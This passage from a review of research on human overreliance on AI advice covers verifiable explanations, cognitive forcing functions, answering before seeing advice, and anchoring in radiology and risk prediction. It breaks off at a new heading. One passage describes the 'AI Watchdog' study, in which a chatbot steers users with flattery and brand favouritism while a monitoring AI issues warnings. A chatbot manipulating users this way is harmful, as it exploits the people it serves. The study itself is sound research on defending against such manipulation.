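The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or with an explanation as well for fewer credits, starting at 50. The offer for the second option fell each time they chose it and rose each time they declined it. After five choices, the offer approached the amount at which the participant found the two options equally attractive. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn route than for written directions. They also gave up about 17 more credits for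 a drawn route on a medium maze than on an easy one. People valued explanations most where the model predicts they save the most effort.

The results support the cost-benefit account of overreliance, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. Every wrong suggestion came with an explanation that exposed the mistake, and recognising a wall takes no training. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations are seldom this good. In an interview for *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, Vasconcelos said that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task.

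### When an explanation allows verification

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached the answer.

They compare such explanations to certificates in computer science, which are solutions that are easy to check even when they are hard to find. For example, finding a way to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match may take exponential time, but checking a colouring only requires looking at each link once. Likewise, finding a way through a maze may mean trying many dead ends, but checking a proposed route only requires following it.

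The same type of explanation can help people verify an AI's answer on one task but not on another. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so. The reader can confirm the answer by reading only that sentence. But if the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights some praise, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, as with the beer reviews.

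Fok and Weld apply this distinction to 29 tasks from earlier studies. People working with AI achieved complementary performance on all five tasks where the explanations allowed verification, but on only three of the other 24. On those three, they also achieved it when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

This striking pattern depends on Fok and Weld's judgments about which explanations allowed verification, and they made those judgments when the results were already known. Some of the judgments are debatable, such as that written reasons allowed verification for trivia questions but not for Bansal and colleagues' LSAT questions.

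Their theory also explains how an AI can help people who are more accurate than it is. Suppose a person can instantly and perfectly tell whether the AI's answer is right, and solves the case alone if it is wrong. Then

accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h

where h is the person's own accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI identifies only 10% of images correctly and the person 80%. Together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. If the AI were right 80% of the time and the person could solve 60% of the remaining cases, they would reach 92%.

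Explanations that show which features influenced the AI rarely allow this kind of check. The AI may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, as with the film review. It may also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a person who notices may reject the answer. Even someone who avoids that mistake has to solve the case from scratch, so the explanation saves no work.

Some answers can't be verified when the decision is made. No explanation can prove that a defendant will reoffend or that a borrower will repay a loan. Fok and Weld therefore object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. By that standard, if two borrowers had identical applications and only one defaulted, following the same advice would be right in one case and wrong in the other. They would call reliance appropriate when the person follows their own judgment or the AI's, whichever is expected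 to be more accurate. This standard is fairer to the reviewer, but an organisation still needs the overreliance rate to know how many errors get through.

Whether a person can verify an answer also depends on what they know. Fok and Weld draw on research by Laughlin and Adamopoulos on how a group member with the right answer convinces the others. One condition is that the others know enough to recognise a correct solution. An explanation that lets a specialist check an answer may therefore be useless to a novice.

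### Written explanations on two different tasks

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations written by language models on visual puzzles and LSAT questions, and got very different results for the two tasks. The participants were university students in science and engineering, who earned 10 Israeli shekels for each correct answer.

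The visual puzzles, called RAVEN matrices, show a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver picks which of eight panels completes the pattern. In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, and could revise their own answer after each step. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but left their confidence about the same (3.66 and 3.61 on a five-point scale). The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

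In the second experiment, 100 students solved ten puzzles each, in five groups of 20. One group worked alone and the other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. A third experiment used ten LSAT questions and four groups of 20. For both tasks, the researchers chose the ten items so that the AI got six right.

| Task and what people saw with the AI's answer | Right advice accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
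|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: nothing further | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT: expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, every group that saw the AI's answer did much better than the students working alone, who got 24.6% right. The four AI groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

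The difference in recovery on the puzzles is less certain than it looks, partly because each group made only 80 decisions about wrong advice. Students with written explanations recovered from the AI's error in 13 of these decisions, and students with probabilities in 30. Across the four AI groups, the differences in recovery narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The two groups also got their advice from different AIs. The written explanations came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on this kind of puzzle. Some of the difference in recovery may come from differences in the mistakes these systems made. These results are from the revised analysis mentioned earlier; the paper's first version made a stronger claim against explanations.

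On the LSAT questions, students who saw written explanations from ChatGPT-5 were clearly the most accurate, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. They accepted more of the AI's correct advice and also corrected more of its errors, so the explanations did more than make the AI persuasive. ChatGPT-5's explanations also helped more than the expert explanations, which came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The evidence on error correction is somewhat weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both, which may be a copying error, and they give comparisons between individual groups only for accuracy. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

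Differences in how hard the explanations are to check could explain the contrast. A reader can compare a written argument with the LSAT passage step by step, because both are text. A reader checking a written explanation of a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes and positions, much like the people who got written directions through a maze. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but the two experiments also differed in the AI models and the quality of the explanations, so they can't show which difference mattered.

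The LSAT result also makes Fok and Weld's classification look too rigid. They counted arguments for LSAT answers as explanations that don't let people verify an answer, but a newer model's arguments helped people find errors on the same kind of question. How well an explanation is written may affect how easily people can check it.

### Showing only part of an explanation

If people accept wrong advice because they don't think hard enough, leaving out part of the explanation might help by making them complete it themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments on this idea. In one, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. All participants saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full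 one.

Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, and full explanations reduced it further. Participants who scored high on Need for Cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, benefited more from the explanations.

Explanations help in these tasks because people can check the solutions. Someone who knows the relevant spelling or grammar rule can quickly see whether a correction follows it. In the network task, a person can add up the lengths along the suggested path, and finding a shorter path proves the suggestion wrong.

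Proving that a path is the shortest is harder, because the person has to rule out all the others. Fok and Weld discuss a similar case, finding the closest of three exits from a maze. They predict that drawing only the route to the AI's chosen exit would not produce complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would. The person needs to compare all three routes to check the AI's answer.

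The advantage of full explanations over partial ones suggests that, on these tasks, making the answer easier to check helped more than making people work harder. Full explanations may not be better everywhere, because when people can't check an explanation, the part that a partial explanation leaves out would not have helped them find errors.

### Annotated brain scans

Doctors can often check a visual explanation by looking at the place it marks. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Their 125 participants, from 10 countries, looked for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Each participant read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan.

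The annotations reduced underreliance and improved diagnoses, especially in difficult cases with bleeding. Participants also became more confident. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives figures from the version later published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, and the AI was right in 80% of cases. When its advice was right and annotated, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). Reading was about 1.8 seconds faster per case, but the difference was not statistically significant.

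These figures show that annotations help people accept correct advice. The odds ratio covers only cases where the AI was right, so the figures don't show whether annotations help people catch the AI's errors. Annotations may also be more useful for catching some errors than others. If the AI marks a bleed that isn't there, the reader can inspect the spot and see no bleed, but if the AI overlooks a bleed, there may be no mark to inspect.

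Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice damaged performance more than accepting wrong advice, partly because correct advice was four times as common. *Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar pattern among more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, where ignoring the AI was the more common and more damaging problem.

In an experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, two groups of radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with help from an AI. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions, was 83.8% in the group that saw explanations and 79.1% in the group that did not. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

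Medical explanations also take effort to check. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists tried simulated tools for judging how far a cancer had spread. They were more willing to adopt a tool with explanations than one without. But many felt that the more detailed explanations weren't worth the effort of interpreting them, and they praised the simplest kind for being easy to use.

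### A test for any explanation

An explanation can help people catch errors when it points to something that would look different if the answer were wrong. For example, people can check a route drawn through a maze by looking for places where it crosses a wall. Highlighting the praise in a film review doesn't help in this way, because a negative review could contain the same words.

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists saw images on which an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease had drawn up to 12 boxes around the areas that contributed most to its diagnosis. The system also drew boxes on healthy eyes that it had wrongly classified as diseased, and the researchers warned the doctors that some boxes might contain healthy tissue. A doctor who looks inside the boxes and finds no sign of disease has a reason to doubt the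 diagnosis.

Bayes' rule shows how much such a check can reveal:

odds that the answer is right, after looking = odds before looking × (chance of seeing this if the answer is right / chance of seeing this if it is wrong)

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time when it diagnoses eye disease (odds of 4 to 1), and the boxes contain a visible sign of disease in 90% of cases where the diagnosis is right and 30% where it is wrong. If the doctor sees a sign in the boxes, the odds that the diagnosis is right rise to 4 × (90 / 30), or 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. If the doctor sees none, the odds fall to 4 × (10 / 70), a probability of about 36%, and the doctor should examine the rest of the image carefully before accepting the diagnosis.

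If the AI instead writes a paragraph that sounds equally convincing whether its answer is right or wrong, the probability that the answer is right stays at 80%, however persuasive the paragraph is. A paragraph that cites a particular sentence in a document or a number in a table can help the reader catch an error, provided they look it up and know enough to notice when it doesn't support the answer.

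## Cognitive forcing functions and what they change

An explanation can expose an error only to someone who examines it. Designers use cognitive forcing functions to make people more likely to do so. The AI's advice and explanation stay the same, but the person has to do something, or wait, before accepting the advice.

### Origins in clinical diagnosis

Cognitive forcing functions come from medicine. Doctors often misdiagnose patients despite having the knowledge they need, because they settle on an answer too early or put the findings together badly. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, wrote about forcing strategies for such errors in 2003. Education teaches clinicians about common errors in advance and relies on them to remember, whereas a forcing function is applied at the moment of decision. It can be a checklist, a diagnostic time-out to review the case, or a requirement to rule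 out an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that such steps improve diagnosis more than education does.

Not every clinical trial has found a benefit. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a checklist called SLOW, which prompted doctors and medical students to ask whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. Participants worked through ten online cases written to provoke biased errors, and half the participants had to complete the checklist before moving on from each case. The checklist group solved 2.8 cases on average and the control group 3.1 (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.94 to 0.45).

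Only 76 of the 300 people who started the trial gave usable answers. The checklist group did not take significantly longer than the control group, so O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether people had simply clicked through the checklist. But in separate interviews, doctors who thought aloud while using the checklist liked it and felt it made them more careful.

### Buçinca and colleagues' experiment

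Buçinca and colleagues applied forcing functions to AI advice in an experiment with 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient in the photograph and suggested removing a low-carbohydrate one instead.

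One condition had no AI. In two plain explanation designs, participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion, the ingredients it had recognised, and the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of four replacements. One of these designs also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three conditions were forcing designs with the same suggestion and explanation:

- On demand: the advice stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button. Earlier research had found that people sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for.
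- Own answer first: participants made a decision without the AI, then saw its advice and could change their decision. This was to keep them from anchoring on the AI's answer.
- Wait: a message that the AI was processing the image stayed on the screen for 30 seconds before the advice appeared. Participants could use the time to form their own view and then compare it with the AI's.

The explanations gave people a way to catch the AI's errors. If a plate contained rice and the AI's list of ingredients did not, anyone who compared the two could see the mistake. The experiment therefore tested whether forcing gets people to use a check they already have. It can't show whether forcing would help when the explanation offers nothing to check.

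Each participant used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of the 12. The main analysis pooled the three forcing designs and compared them with the two plain designs.

| Outcome | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: right ingredient chosen | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: AI's ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
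| AI wrong: another wrong ingredient chosen | – | 27% | 26% |
| AI wrong: ingredient and replacement both right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All questions: right ingredient chosen | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: ingredient and replacement both right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced acceptance of the ingredient it suggested from 64% to 48% and raised correct choices from 8% to 27%. But people without any AI chose the right ingredient on 49% of the same questions. Wrong advice with a plain explanation therefore lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of them. On these questions, forcing also raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the right replacement from 3% to 9%, but the fall in acceptance of the AI's full suggestion, from 30% to 26%, was not statistically significant.

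The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, so the experiment doesn't show which works best. Some later papers misdescribe the designs. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, write that Buçinca and colleagues required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of the conditions did. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, mention a choice between seeing the AI's suggestion and seeing its confidence. No condition offered that choice, and the confidence figure was part of one of the plain designs.

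### What forcing cost when the AI was right

Buçinca and colleagues had expected forcing to improve accuracy over all questions, but it did not. Participants found the right ingredient 56% of the time with plain explanations and 57% with forcing. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have done some harm when the AI was right. The paper doesn't report accuracy on those questions separately, but the other figures give an estimate:

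accuracy when the AI is right = (overall accuracy − 0.25 × accuracy when the AI is wrong) / 0.75

This gives (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72% for plain explanations and (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67% for forcing. Forcing therefore lowered scores by roughly five percentage points on questions where the AI was right. This estimate is approximate because the published figures are rounded averages from a statistical model. The standard error of each overall score is about two points, so the true drop could be zero or twice as large.

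In 100 questions, forcing would lead to about 4.8 more correct answers where the AI was wrong and about 3.8 fewer where it was right. The net effect could be worse with a more accurate AI. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the other rates stayed the same, forcing would add about one correct answer and lose nearly five.

Forcing made people better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more likely to reject advice. Participants given plain explanations accepted about 72% of right suggestions and 64% of wrong ones, a gap of 8 points. With forcing, the figures were about 67% and 48%, a gap of 19 points.

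At least some of the people given forcing functions must have used the AI's advice more selectively. If they had just ignored it more often, for example by never clicking the button to see it, their overall accuracy should have fallen, because people without AI found the right ingredient on only about 40% of the questions where the AI was right. Ignoring the AI often enough to reach 27% accuracy on the questions where it was wrong would have left them with an overall accuracy of about 50%, well below the 57% they achieved.

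Even so, everyone was less accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time. Rejecting the AI's correct suggestions lowered participants' accuracy more than forcing raised it by helping them catch the AI's errors.

Both accounts of overreliance can explain why forcing helped. Buçinca and colleagues designed it to interrupt quick judgment. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that forcing functions can also be understood as changing the effort and time needed to engage with the task. Someone who has to answer first has already done the work that accepting the advice would have saved, and someone who has to wait 30 seconds saves no time by accepting immediately. Participants rated the task as about equally difficult with forcing and with plain explanations (2.84 and 2.86 on a five-point scale). This is a little surprising if forcing made them think harder, though a single rating is a crude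 measure of effort.

### Lower trust and preference

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between how well a design reduces overreliance and how much people like it. The average ratings support this only weakly. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex than the plain ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted them slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and wanted slightly less to use them frequently (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant.

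The stronger evidence is correlational. Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse on questions where the AI was wrong. Higher trust was also correlated with accepting more of the AI's wrong ingredients, but not with accepting more of its right ones. Participants who found the task harder were better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

These correlations don't show that a design has to annoy people to work. Participants gave their ratings after answering the questions, so those who had noticed the AI's errors had good reason to trust it less. People who trusted AI from the start may also have accepted more of its errors under any design. The finding still matters when choosing between designs, because the one that scores better in a satisfaction survey could be the one that leads people to accept more errors. People who can choose their tools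 may also avoid one that slows them down.

### Who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues wanted to know whether cognitive forcing mainly helped people who already had an advantage. They used four questions to measure Need for Cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median score. People high in Need for Cognition performed better overall.

| Outcome | High: plain | High: forcing | Low: plain | Low: forcing |
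|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: right ingredient chosen | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| AI wrong: AI's ingredient accepted | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| AI wrong: ingredient and replacement both right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| All questions: ingredient and replacement both right | 44% | 43% | 25% | 21% |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient, by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group. Only the high group improved significantly on the complete decision, and only that group accepted the AI's wrong ingredient significantly less often. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups.

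That conclusion is plausible but not firmly established, because the researchers tested each group separately. A significant effect in one group but not the other doesn't show that the effects differ. The two groups had similar gains on the choice of ingredient.

Enjoying effortful thinking did not by itself protect people from wrong advice. With plain explanations, the high group accepted 77% of the AI's wrong ingredients and the low group 50%, but the low group was no better at finding the right answer because its members more often chose some other wrong ingredient. The high group trusted and preferred the forcing designs significantly less than the plain ones, while the low group's ratings barely changed. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that the low group, which gains least from mild steps, might accept stricter ones, but they did not test this.

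Need for Cognition may matter more when people choose how to use an AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants could use a language model while learning, and those higher in the trait were less likely to have it produce the answers for them (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82). Other differences between the participants may explain this association.

### When the AI writes text

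In the meal experiment, participants had to choose between the AI's ingredient and another one. People using text from a language model can keep part of it, rewrite it or combine it with their own words, so a forcing function that makes them compare two answers may work differently.

In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 employees of a large company to write replies to questions about topics such as parental leave and travel policy. The replies were meant to train a customer-support model and had to agree with a reference document. Participants also saw a reply drafted by a language model. In half of the eight tasks, the draft was a hallucination, a plausible answer that the document did not support.

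Each participant had one of three forcing functions in half of their tasks. One group had to write a reply before seeing the AI's draft. Another had to read the document before seeing the rest of the task. For the third, coloured highlights marked the sentences in the document most similar to the draft. The highlights are more of a checking aid than a forcing function, since they don't require people to do anything.

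The forcing functions improved the replies overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. With about 11 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The drafts also came from versions of Flan-T5, a very old language model, and hallucinations from current models may be harder or easier to spot.

Some participants wrote a correct reply and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. An employee who asks how long disability pay lasts could then receive two different answers in one message. In the meal experiment, participants who disagreed with the AI had to choose one ingredient, but people writing text can include both answers. Having them answer first therefore doesn't ensure that they decide which answer is right.

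The group that wrote first also used more of the AI's text in tasks without that step. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that participants were making up for the effort they had spent on other tasks. But people may just use less of the AI's text when they have already written their own.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 150 people, tested adding a forcing function to a warning. Participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them using manipulative tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand. A second AI system monitored the conversation. In one group, it displayed a warning when it detected manipulation. In another, participants also had to write a response to the warning.

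Without any protection, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. The plain warning reduced this to 53.7%, a significant difference. For example, 50% of the unprotected group chose a worse-rated, more expensive hotel, compared with 13% of the group with plain warnings. People who had to write a response followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups.

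The added step therefore showed no benefit, but with 30 people per group, the experiment doesn't establish that it did harm. As one explanation, the researchers suggest that writing a response took attention away from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. They also counted compliance only with manipulative recommendations, so the results don't show whether the plain warning made people reject good ones too.

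*AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study of mental health emergencies by Vejandla and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of a biased AI. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations also reduced overreliance less than full ones did. Ghosh and colleagues, however, reduced overreliance with questions about the assumptions behind an AI's plan. These results suggest that the task a forcing step gives people matters more than the effort it takes.

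### Effort and reflection without planted errors

Other researchers have studied whether forcing keeps people involved in their writing, but not whether it helps them catch errors. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs alone, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six chatbots that were deliberately harder to use. One of the six made people draft a response before it replied. Another required prompts of at least 20 words, and a third showed its replies only while the user held down four keys.

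All six raised people's workload and their sense that the writing was their own. People needed about 3.2 minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot, and the 20-word minimum added another 3.4 minutes. For a task this short, the added steps used up all the time the chatbot had saved, and each of the six took longer on average than writing with no AI.

Most of the six also helped people remember what they had written, but drafting a response first did not. Whether the effort was useful depended on what people had to think about. One participant said the long prompts made them think and contribute more of their own points. Another complained that the text kept disappearing, so they had to think about how to work around that instead of developing their ideas.

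Welzel and Vincent built a gentler measure, a writing interface that shows people, as they write, how closely their text matches an AI's. They built it after their main experiment, in which 47 participants wrote about a short story and those who saw a complete answer from an AI wrote texts that were more similar to it. Four students tried the interface while thinking aloud, and it seemed to make them more aware of what they were taking from the AI. None of the AI's suggestions in the main experiment were misleading, so the study doesn't show whether such feedback would help people catch a wrong answer.

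### Whether the effect lasts

Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment spent about 15 minutes on it and answered 13 questions with each design, including a practice question, so they had little time to get used to the forcing step. Someone who reviews AI advice every day might learn to click the button without thinking, enter a token first answer or check their messages during the wait. The step would then take time without making them examine the advice.

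People can apparently start doing this quickly. One participant in Chen and Gero's hour-long study met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another by pasting in text the chatbot had already written. The software's check for padded prompts did not catch everything. The doctors who completed the SLOW checklist without taking significantly longer may have been doing something similar.

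Physicians also develop alert fatigue, in which they stop paying attention to frequent warnings. *Who Does What?* mentions it in connection with findings that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse. Unlike an alert, which people can ignore, a forcing step requires them to do something before they continue, but they can do it without much thought.

None of these studies followed people long enough to measure whether, or how quickly, the benefit fades. To find out, researchers would have to observe the same people for weeks, with errors planted throughout, and compare their recovery rates at the beginning and the end. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design such experiments.

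Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would at least save time, since a 30-second wait adds up to 50 minutes over 100 recommendations but only five minutes over ten. People might also take longer to get used to a step they see less often. To predict which cases are likely to benefit, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the AI's uncertainty and the person's Need for Cognition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* likewise treats Need for Cognition as an important difference between users when adapting the AI's support to them. But if the system relies mainly on the AI's uncertainty, the person will get no forcing step when the AI is confident and wrong.

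## Judging first and delaying the AI's answer

Two of the forcing designs in the meal experiment changed only the timing of the advice. One had people answer before seeing it, and the other made them wait 30 seconds for it. Both are based on the assumption that advice does more harm if people see it before they have formed a view.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number or answer to pull later judgment towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1974 that this happens because people start from the figure in front of them and adjust it, but stop as soon as they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose a loan officer working alone would put an applicant's risk of default at 30%. If the officer first sees an algorithm's estimate of 60%, they might adjust it down to 50% and stop. If they write down 30% before seeing the estimate, they might adjust upwards and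 stop at 40%, ten points lower than in the first case, even though they have the same information.

People who answer first therefore still anchor, but on their own answer instead of the AI's. This helps when they are right and does harm when the AI is.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe anchoring with a formula that resembles the one Agarwal and colleagues used for radiologists:

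belief in an answer ∝ (evidence from the case)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β × (prior belief)^γ

An unbiased person has all three exponents equal to 1. Anchoring on the AI means that β is above 1, and confirmation bias, or clinging to prior beliefs, means that γ is above 1. Rastogi and colleagues also draw on research that treats stopping the adjustment early as a reasonable compromise, because adjusting takes time and effort. This view is close to the cost-benefit account of overreliance, and it predicts that people with more time will move further from a wrong anchor.

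Professionals can also be swayed by an answer they see first. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each gap is probably due to correct suggestions helping radiologists who were unsure.

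### Early experiments on answering first

In an early test of the three-step design (answer, see the advice, revise or keep), Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had crowd workers predict risks from short written profiles. One set of 1,156 people estimated how likely criminal defendants were to be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial. Another 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to default. Each person judged 40 profiles, and Green and Chen scored every prediction by

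score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave a 30% risk to a borrower who repaid would score 1 − 0.3², or 0.91.

| Who made the prediction | Pretrial score | Loan score |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People shown the algorithm's estimate at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People answering first, before seeing the estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
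| The same people, after seeing the estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Answering first gave the best human scores in both settings, ahead of designs that added explanations or feedback on each outcome. The advantage over just showing the estimate was statistically significant but tiny. Green and Chen calculate that making the algorithm about 1% better would have had the same effect.

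Participants made most of their improvement over unaided people before they saw the algorithm's estimate for the case they were judging. In the pretrial setting, their first answers were 0.022 better than those of people who never saw the algorithm, and seeing the estimate added another 0.010. Green and Chen think that participants learned from the algorithm's estimates on earlier cases. Answering first may therefore have worked partly as practice, with the algorithm's estimate as a model answer.

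Answering first showed little sign of making people better at spotting the algorithm's mistakes. People who answered first gave the estimate no more weight when it was closer to the outcome. This is a demanding test, because a 30% risk can be the best possible estimate for a defendant who then misses court. Across the experiment's conditions, scores were higher where people matched the algorithm more often, so the good results don't show that people resisted it. Answering first did reduce a racial disparity. People who saw the estimate at once departed from it in a way that raised black defendants' predicted risk by 2.3 percentage points relative to white defendants', compared with 0.6 points among people who answered first.

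### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the procedure on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers. The AI gave its confidence in each finding and put a red flag next to findings at 60% or more.

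The flag made it possible to measure anchoring quite directly. Findings at 59% and 61% confidence have almost the same evidence behind them, but only the second gets a flag. If radiologists report the second much more often, the flag is probably influencing them. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that reporting jumped at the threshold by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's output at once and by 11 points among those who answered first.

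Answering first therefore weakened the AI's influence, but it did so whether the AI was right or wrong. Among the findings on which experts were most likely to agree, so that the right answer was most certain, the results were:

| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences are no larger than the statistical uncertainty in a study this small, and overall accuracy was similar in the two groups (91% and 90%). If the differences are real, answering first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when it is wrong. It would then improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. Anchoring was also weak on critical findings, which need immediate care. Radiologists reported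 67% of the flagged critical findings when they saw the AI at once and 65% when they answered first.

The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with it. Participants in the hotel-review experiment were more willing to change their answers, but still kept most of their wrong ones when the AI was right. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. They also cite research that links reversing a decision to more regret, even when the reversal improved the outcome.

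Another drawback of answering first was that radiologists were less inclined to seek a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported a finding that it had not flagged, they said they would ask a colleague 6% of the time, compared with 11% for radiologists who saw the AI's answer at once. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. Disagreement with the AI could be a useful warning that a case is difficult, and radiologists who had already made up their minds seemed to pay less attention to it.

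Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the procedure did not measurably slow the work. But individual radiologists' averages ranged from one to six minutes, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected with only 19 participants. Those who answered first rated the AI much lower for making them faster (2.5 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). They also found it useful on 17% of images, against 36% in the other group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

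Results with other groups vary. Fogliato and colleagues mention that an earlier crowdsourcing experiment by Fogliato and two other researchers detected no anchoring and no difference in performance between the two orders.

### Clinicians working with a language model

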